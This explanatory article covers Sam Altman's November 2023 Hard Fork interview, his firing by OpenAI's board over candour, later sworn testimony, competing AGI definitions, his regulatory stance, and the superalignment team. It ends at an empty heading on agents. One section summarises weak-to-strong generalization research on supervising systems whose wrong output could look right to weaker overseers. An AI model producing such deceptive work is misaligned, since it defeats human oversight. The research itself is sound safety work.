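# Sam Altman's Hard Fork interview of November 2023, recorded two days before OpenAI fired him

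## What was the interview, and why was Altman fired two days later?

On Wednesday 15 November 2023, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the journalists who host the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*, interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. OpenAI's board fired him that Friday. The interview came out the following Monday, when it was still unclear whether he would return. By Tuesday night he had reached an agreement to come back.

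Altman proposed the interview when Newton ran into him a few days before OpenAI's developer conference in early November. He suggested they talk about the long-term future of AI, Newton recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the edition of his newsletter that went out with the episode. The hosts and Altman discussed ChatGPT's first year, artificial general intelligence, copyright, open-source models, the changes Altman expected in society, and how to build AI responsibly and avoid the worst outcomes. The firing gave the recording new interest as a long statement of Altman's views from what Newton called "the final hours before OpenAI got turned upside-down". The hosts ran all of it in The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), ahead of their usual Friday slot and after a discussion of the weekend's events. The Daily, the newspaper's daily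 news podcast, broadcast the conversation again on 24 November as *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023). Its producers hoped the interview would shed light on how Altman had become a controversial figure inside his own company.

ChatGPT was then two weeks short of its first anniversary. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was the leading frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). OpenAI had just announced GPTs at its conference. These were customised versions of ChatGPT, meant as a first step towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending email or running code. Demand was so heavy that the company had paused new paid sign-ups.

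OpenAI's stated goal was, and still is, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Definitions differ, so the meaning of a claim about AGI depends heavily on which one the speaker is using. The company followed a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems so that society could adapt to each. It also researched alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as its users and society want. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on what it called superalignment, the same problem for systems more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, co-led the team.

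### Who could dismiss him

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Platformer, they had considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one, and they had rejected an ordinary venture-backed company because they did not want one profit-seeking firm to control superintelligence. Four years later, they turned to private investors to cover the cost of training large models. They created a for-profit company to take the money and placed it under the nonprofit, so that the nonprofit's directors ("the board") controlled both. The board could dismiss the chief executive and, under OpenAI's charter, stop the attempt to build AGI. Its duty was to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI, even where this cost investors money. In November 2023, investors valued the company at as much as $90 billion. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on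 the board.

Six people sat on the board that month. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were employees. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per philanthropic dollar and was an early funder of research on the long-term dangers of AI. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had left the board in March 2023, and Shivon Zilis also resigned around that time, according to Altman's testimony as Lopatto (2026) reported it for The Verge. The three independent directors were not a majority, so they could remove Altman only if Sutskever or Brockman voted with them, and Sutskever did.

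Those four signed the document terminating Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November. On Friday they told him, made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and announced the change in a short blog post. Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, quit in solidarity. Over the weekend the directors negotiated about bringing both men back. While they were deciding, Altman texted Murati to ask which way things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the two men returned. Murati's name was first on it, and Sutskever, who had apologised that morning for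 his part in the firing, also signed. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

### The explanations of that week

The only reason the directors gave in their announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They gave no example then or in the following days.

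Others commented on the reasons for the firing, and Platformer collected their statements at the time. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the directors had to act if OpenAI was to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Some employees took him to mean that Altman was developing the technology too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". After Shear took over, he also denied that the directors had removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". He said their reasoning was completely different but did not explain it.

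Lightcap's statement deserves less weight than Shear's. Lightcap was not a director and was trying to hold together a company whose staff were in revolt, whereas Shear had been talking to the directors. But Shear's denial is narrower than it looks. A board can have no disagreement with its chief executive over any particular safety decision and still conclude that it cannot rely on what he reports about safety. If the directors thought this, Sutskever's remark and Shear's are both true.

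With so little information, people speculated about the cause. Some suspected a frightening technical advance. Others pointed to Altman's outside ventures, including a planned chip company that might have sped up AI development considerably, and to the release of the GPTs, which had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. The popular story among accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, was that effective altruists had staged a coup. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, calls that story false and says Altman's allies did much to spread it. Mowshowitz is himself very worried about AI risk, and might have been expected to welcome a board that acted on the same worry.

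### What came out later

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the first inquiry for OpenAI's reconstituted board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the board fired Altman because trust between him and the previous directors had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined or whether they found them true. The summary supports the view that trust was the issue, but contains very little about whether the distrust was deserved.

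Toner gave her version on a podcast two months later. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and in some cases had lied to them outright, until the four who fired him concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She denied that any technical advance had scared them. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her best-known example, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had failed to disclose his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and had on several occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

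The ChatGPT example is perhaps the weakest of these. OpenAI released the chatbot as a modest research preview, and an executive who expects little from a launch may not think to tell his directors about it, whether or not he should. The claim about safety processes is more serious, and reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal provides a specific example. According to the summary of her account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. A director can check a statement like that against the record, unlike a general complaint about someone's manner.

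Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the board in 2023, at the directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The memo included screenshots, as the lawyers' questions in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025 confirm. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that, by several accounts, much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever and Murati are therefore not wholly independent witnesses, and agreement between the memo and her testimony is weaker evidence than it first appears.

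In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker that drew on Sutskever's memo and on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. The reporters described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's complaints are useful mainly because he left long before ChatGPT and had no part in the quarrels of 2023. However, Sutskever and Amodei both now run competitors of OpenAI, which matters when weighing their claims.

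### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

A jury in Oakland, California, heard much of this in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money, was suing Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit and the two executives removed from their posts, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk also owned a rival AI company. His lawyers had strong reason to focus on Altman's honesty, so they questioned under oath the people who had fired him and the executive who had helped them.

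In a recorded deposition, Toner repeated that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, and said she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). She testified that the directors had cited "a pattern of behavior" concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), and she named no single decisive offence. McCauley described similar worries and spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. She also said that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, and that she had come to doubt whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (Bay City News, 2026).

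Murati's evidence bears most directly on safety. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's, and had the model reviewed anyway as a precaution. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), The Verge's report of the day's testimony, gives this account and identifies the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models.

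The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper GPT-4 that OpenAI had announced at its developer conference nine days before the *Hard Fork* interview. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named it the next day when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none. Murati, however, said there was a review because she insisted on it. Her account is sworn and first-hand, while Molo was giving an expert an assumption to comment on, so his question does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released unreviewed. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe.

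Murati presented her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" rather than as dissent over safety. A list of complaints she wrote in September 2022 supports this, since it was largely about panic, shifting priorities and people going around her. She also said that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She did not defend the firing, which she thought had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner was scathing about Murati, who she said was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman, but that Murati would not tell her own team so once it was public.

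A text Murati sent Altman that weekend may explain the directors' thinking better than anything they published. She had just heard their reasons, and she told him that they did not care if everyone quit; they just didn't want his "hand on agi". This is her paraphrase, sent to Altman in the middle of a crisis, but it fits the other evidence. The directors had stopped believing him, and they thought the head of a company trying to build AGI was the person they most needed to be able to believe. They had not caught him in one reckless act, and the evidence does not show them objecting to the speed of any particular release. On this reading, they fired him over a lack of candour, which mattered so much to them because of safety.

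### Altman's answers, and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he attributed the trouble with the directors to misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board". Under Molo's questioning, he admitted that he had occasionally lied and that he had heard people call him deceptive. He also questioned the directors' stated reason for firing him. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, according to the Daily Journal, and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning".

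This argument has some merit. Directors who are sure that a man can't be trusted with AGI do not usually invite him back within a day, and in his texts that Sunday night Altman asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But by Saturday they faced the possible loss of the whole company, and people under that pressure will bargain over things they believe. The directors ended the weekend by appointing Shear and declaring that they stood by their decision. Sutskever's change of heart can be read the same way. He testified that he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not withdraw what he had written in the memo.

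The jury rejected Musk's suit a week later (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because he had filed it too late. Jurors therefore didn't have to decide whether Altman had deceived his board, and the verdict leaves that question open. The remaining evidence is sworn testimony, mostly from people who had fallen out with him, and his own sworn denial.

### Where matters stood on the day of the interview

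The directors had nearly finished deliberating when Roose and Newton interviewed Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Reuters also reports that he collected evidence for about a year, while ABC7 News says months. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says Altman responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". The four signatures came the day after the interview.

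Altman seems to have known none of this. According to Lopatto's report, he testified that the news completely shocked him, and no witness has contradicted him on that. The hosts did not know either; Newton wrote that he found the firing "as stunning as anyone". Listeners first heard the interview after Altman had been fired, but he recorded it as a chief executive who expected to be at work the following week. His answers therefore cannot have been a reply to charges that nobody had yet put to him.

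## What did Altman mean by AGI, and have his tests been met?

When Roose and Newton raised the subject of AGI, Altman called it "a ridiculous and meaningless term", then said a system would have to discover new physics to count as AGI. His complaint makes more sense as one about how loosely people use the term, since he couldn't have a test for a word he thought had no meaning.

Altman told the hosts that the rate of progress mattered more than the label, and that no agreed milestone would mark AGI's arrival. So far he has been right about the milestone. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Australian specialists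 disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American, described how the meaning of the term, once confined to technical papers, had slipped.

The rate of progress has also been hard to track. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that once a model scores close to the maximum on a test, that test can't show how much better the next model is. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, lists 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system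 explores and solves unfamiliar environments.

### Four standards

The hosts presented Altman with a scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published that month in *Levels of AGI* (2023). *Levels of AGI* grades a system by comparing it with people. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of such adults, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system beats everybody. To count as general, the system must perform at its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scheme should suit anyone who shares Altman's dislike of the yes-or-no question, because people can track a system's progress without deciding which level counts as AGI.

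Roose and Newton also offered a simpler definition, a system that can do "any cognitive task that a human can". The word "any" makes this standard very demanding, because a system fails if it can't do even one kind of mental work that some people can.

OpenAI's official definition of AGI comes from its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires less breadth than the hosts did, since "most" work is enough, but it also requires the system to outperform people and to do so without close direction.

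Altman's own test for AGI, the discovery of new physics, differs from the one in OpenAI's Charter. He told the hosts that a system could create great economic value and still fall short of his test, so a system could satisfy the Charter while Altman declined to call it AGI. A program that found a new law of nature but could not do ordinary work such as payroll would pass his test and fail the Charter's. A claim that OpenAI "has AGI" can therefore be true by one standard and false by the other.

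The table takes GPT-4 and the best public systems of late 2026 through all four.

| Standard | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | Emerging | Probably Competent overall, and far higher in mathematics |
| Any cognitive task a human can do | No | No |
| OpenAI's Charter | No | No if physical work counts, disputed if it doesn't |
| Discovery of new physics | No | Only on a generous reading |

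GPT-4 clearly met neither the hosts' standard nor the Charter's. It could pass many professional exams and write useful code, but it made elementary mistakes in reasoning and needed a person to direct it at almost every step. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging. The systems of 2026 are harder to judge.

### Newton's second phase

Altman thought the models of 2023 could not reason well or come up with new research ideas. He illustrated this with a story he credited to Ilya Sutskever. Isaac Newton began by studying textbooks, and a system trained on human writing can go a long way by doing the same. Newton then invented calculus, which was in none of those textbooks. In this comparison, GPT-4 was still at the textbook stage.

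Within a year of the interview, OpenAI had a model that could reason. It released o1 in September 2024, having trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through many intermediate steps before answering. That December its successor, o3, scored up to 87.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles designed so that they can't be solved from memory. GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model released earlier that year, had scored about 5 percent.

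Research ideas took longer. In late 2025 Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, set a target of a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. When Astra came out that month, Pachocki said it was the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space, but this was OpenAI's assessment of its own system. Even a good intern, unlike Newton, mostly works on problems that somebody else has picked.

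Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. This conjecture of 1859 about how the primes are distributed was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Generations of mathematicians had read the relevant textbooks and failed to prove it, so producing the proof took more than summarising what people had already written. On any ordinary understanding of Sutskever's story, this belongs to the second phase. A stricter test would require new concepts that, like calculus, open up questions nobody had been able to ask. The proof answers a question a human posed long ago, so it would not meet that test, but few human mathematicians would meet it either.

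In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published results that seem much less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task.

The tasks were ordinary. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises an earlier round of eleven, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a model had to gather context and use tools, as a member of staff would. The top models in that earlier round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In the research tasks of the November round, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and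 had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

The most likely reason AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis yet fail at a short research article is that proofs are easier to check. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often verify it, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also train a model on enormous numbers of these problems because the marking is automatic. Nobody has an automatic way to mark whether an article leads with the right finding. Hong and colleagues make the related point that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and so overstate how well a model will do at a job.

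Altman made discovery the test for AGI and allowed that a system might be very valuable commercially without passing it, so he more or less assumed that discovery would be the last ability to arrive. In mathematics, however, AI systems made discoveries before they could do office work dependably.

Epoch's finding shows that the hosts' standard has not been met, since Epoch's employees are human and can do tasks that the models can't. It is weaker evidence on the Google DeepMind scale. Epoch's staff are presumably well above the median for people who write research reports, so a model could fall short of them and still be Competent, though it could hardly be Expert at every task.

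The Charter's test is harder to apply. Read literally, "most economically valuable work" includes nursing, building and cooking, and no one claims that AI outperforms people at those. Altman said in July 2026 that robots were two or three years from the kind of mass adoption ChatGPT had, according to 龙's report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If only work at a computer counts, whether AI has met the test is disputed. Latent Space had early access to Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on practical tasks, and judged it one of a new class of models fully capable of an AI engineer's job. But software is another field where a machine can check much of the work, and Epoch's results are a reason not to assume that AI is as capable in other desk jobs.

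### New physics

None of the mathematics meets Altman's test as he worded it, because he specified physics. Astra set new records on several physics evaluations, as Fried reports, but somebody has to know the answers to grade such an evaluation, so a high score on one can't be a discovery.

The closest thing to a pass is probably a result OpenAI announced in February 2026 about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally thought that one type of gluon interaction had zero amplitude at the simplest level of calculation, meaning that it doesn't happen. A group that included physicists from Harvard and Cambridge worked out some small cases by hand under special conditions. GPT-5.2 spotted the pattern and proposed a general formula with a nonzero value, which an internal OpenAI model then proved.

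The gluon formula was a new result in physics, and Altman's phrase "discover new physics" is loose enough to cover it. But the formula follows from equations that physicists have accepted for about fifty years, and humans chose the problem. If the phrase means finding out something about nature that existing theories don't already imply, as Newton did with gravity, the formula doesn't qualify.

A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would raise the same difficulty, because the equations are nineteenth-century physics but a proof about their solutions would be mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and whether they always have well-behaved solutions is a famous open question. In an October 2026 interview with the Stripe co-founder John Collison, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman discussed OpenAI's internal experiments on proving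 problems of this kind.

Unlike a mathematical proof, a new physical theory needs experiments to confirm it, and these take time and equipment. AI could already have proposed a correct new law without anyone knowing yet. So the failure to meet Altman's test, read strictly, is weaker evidence about the systems' intelligence than he may have intended.

### What he has said since

As he had in the interview, Altman continued to disparage the term AGI and still use it. In 2024 OpenAI introduced five levels to replace the yes-or-no question: chatbots, reasoners, agents, "innovators" that can aid invention, and systems able to do the work of a whole organisation. His physics test would fall at about the fourth level. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to each of the five levels, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Yet he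 wrote that same month that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

Altman became more definite in 2026. In July he said AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was near the threshold, according to 龙. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME report published on 26 August, says he forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. About a week later, just before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Altman called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The quotation is from Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a bot-written blog post that draws on the Guardian, so its exact wording deserves some caution, though it is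 in character.

Altman's TIME forecast is more precise about when AGI will arrive than anything he said in 2023, but less precise about what would count as AGI. Outsiders can debate whether a gluon formula is new physics because the result is public, but they cannot inspect an internal system, and Altman alone decides whether it is "a system he would call AGI."

### The word in the Microsoft contract

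In 2023 the definition also had financial consequences, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's public description of its structure used the Charter's definition and left the board to determine when the company had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. That was very different from Altman's standard, which profit alone could never meet.

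Altman's standard for AGI would have suited Microsoft better than the Charter's. If the board had waited for a system to discover new physics before declaring AGI, Microsoft would have kept its rights to any lucrative systems built in the meantime. His high standard was therefore not simply modesty about OpenAI's technology, though that doesn't mean he chose it for Microsoft's sake.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote these terms in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI could previously make alone. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI. A declaration would still have some consequences, since OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI.

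By the time Astra launched, the trigger no longer existed. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had that contractual role and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using the word as marketing. Under the October 2025 terms, a panel of experts would have ruled on a formal declaration of AGI, and revenue would have depended on the ruling. No panel had to rule when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the end of a press briefing in September 2026.

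## Where did Altman stand between safety and speed?

Roose and Newton asked Altman whether he was secretly an accelerationist. They had some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI kept releasing products quickly even though Altman had asked the US Senate earlier in 2023 to regulate his industry and had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Accelerationism was also becoming fashionable in Silicon Valley. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a 5,200-word manifesto against sceptics of technology (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*).

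Altman rejected an "all gas, no brakes" approach to AI and placed himself between people who wanted to go as fast as possible and people who wanted to stop. He expected AI to do a great deal of good, but said it could be disastrous if people handled it carelessly.

Nearly anyone running an AI company could have given that answer. It is informative only if the speaker says what he would slow down for. Altman was more specific about agents, regulation and the alignment of superhuman systems.

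### Agents, and the quarrel listeners heard

Altman called the GPTs embarrassing, and they could do very little unsupervised. He also said it would be a bad idea to turn powerful agents loose on the internet. The two remarks fit together under iterative deployment, because the GPTs were weak enough to release early.

Sutskever reportedly took the release much worse. Platformer noted that agents were a top concern of safety researchers. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes do harm only if a person acts on them, an agent may do damage before anyone looks. If the report about Sutskever is right, he was probably angry about the direction, or how the company had decided on it, rather than about what the GPTs could do in November 2023.

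When the hosts introduced the recording after the firing, they saw Altman as an optimist running a company whose board was less optimistic. Less than two months before, Newton had already asked Toner on stage whether she would ever use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she had not answered. Much of Silicon Valley interpreted the firing the same way that weekend. Lichtenberg described a fight between accelerationists and "doomers", but acknowledged that nobody outside knew exactly why the directors had acted. Andreessen posted "E/acc!", the accelerationists' slogan. The investor David Sacks wanted founders and investors to take over the board and turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company.

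Later evidence only modestly supports this reading. The directors testified mostly about candour and oversight, and the WilmerHale lawyers blamed a loss of trust, not the pace of development. The gap in outlook was also narrower than the slogans implied. Sutskever had signed the same statement on extinction risk as Altman and had spent years building the systems he worried about.

Toner had just published criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Platformer cited a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less from confidence that it would benefit society than from fear that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Directors with a duty to put safety first had reason to worry about a company that set its timetable that way. They probably did worry, but that doesn't show they fired Altman for that reason, and the sworn evidence is about why they fired him.

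The interview is good evidence of what Altman was willing to say publicly about risk in mid-November 2023. It is no evidence of whether he was candid with his directors, because he could have given the same answers whether or not he had misled them. Listeners who thought he sounded like a man about to be fired for recklessness were reading that into the interview.

### Rules for the largest models

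Altman wanted governments to regulate frontier models but not smaller ones. He also wanted the rules to apply to models based on their tested capabilities rather than computing power.

Two weeks earlier, President Biden had set a threshold based on computing power. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and to share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no model released by then.

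A limit on computing power is easy to administer because a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed the limit, and an inspector can check the arithmetic. But the limit doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. Altman's alternative avoids this problem, but it depends on tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities, and developers can run those tests only on a model that is at least partly trained.

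The hosts also raised a charge they attributed to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, that big AI companies were warning of extinction to bring in rules that would keep out competitors. Altman replied that the rules he favoured would apply to OpenAI and a few companies like it, and would spare startups and open-source developers. This is a fair reply for small competitors, but it's less convincing for a startup that grows, because the rules would start to apply to it at about the time it became a threat to OpenAI.

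OpenAI's later conduct counts against Ng's theory, but it does not flatter the company. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules. The bill used the 10^26 threshold, so OpenAI could have used Altman's objection from the interview. But Kwon's main argument was about who should regulate, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that the letter did not criticise any of its provisions. The governor vetoed the bill.

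Altman's own position also changed. In May 2023 he proposed to the Senate a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI behaved more like a company that wanted few binding rules on itself than one that wanted regulation as a barrier against rivals, which would have welcomed a licensing system. Wanting few rules is ordinary for a company, but it differs from what Altman told *Hard Fork*.

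The pattern recurred in New York, according to Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for weakening the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI had expressed support for the law when the governor signed it, while still asking for a single federal standard. The final version, like a similar Californian law, requires a company to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

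### The superalignment team

Altman offered OpenAI's superalignment research as evidence that the company was preparing for much more capable systems, and he said a first result would come soon. The research addressed a limitation in how companies trained chatbots in 2023. People compared a model's answers, and the company trained the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can rate a million lines of code by reading them, and a system more capable than its supervisors might produce work that looks right to them but is wrong.

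The result arrived a month after the interview. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, could not experiment on superhuman systems, so they scaled the problem down and let a small model play the part of the human. First they trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, errors included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers, which showed the best it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap the strong model had closed despite its poor teacher:

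share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would also score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap. That rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to reward the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. The strong model evidently had much of the relevant ability already, and the flawed labels were enough to bring it out. But plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, the task closest to how companies align their chatbots.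 Burns and colleagues also warned that a small model's errors may be unlike a human's, and that human errors might be easier for a superhuman system to imitate.

So Altman kept his promise of an early result, and the result was a serious one. OpenAI had pledged in July 2023 to give the problem 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, five months after the result, Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team that had produced it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had at times struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received its 20 percent and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

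OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work through the rest of its research, where it would have more effect. Altman agreed with Leike, saying the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The pledge of computing power was loosely worded. A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years, is far less than a fifth of everything OpenAI had in any later year, and the company could have given the team little in its first year and still met the total. After dissolving the team, it could have spent the remainder on alignment elsewhere, but it has published no figures that would let anyone check. Altman did not refute the most important complaint, that the people doing the research he had cited in the interview could not get the computing power they needed for it.

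### An agent on the open internet

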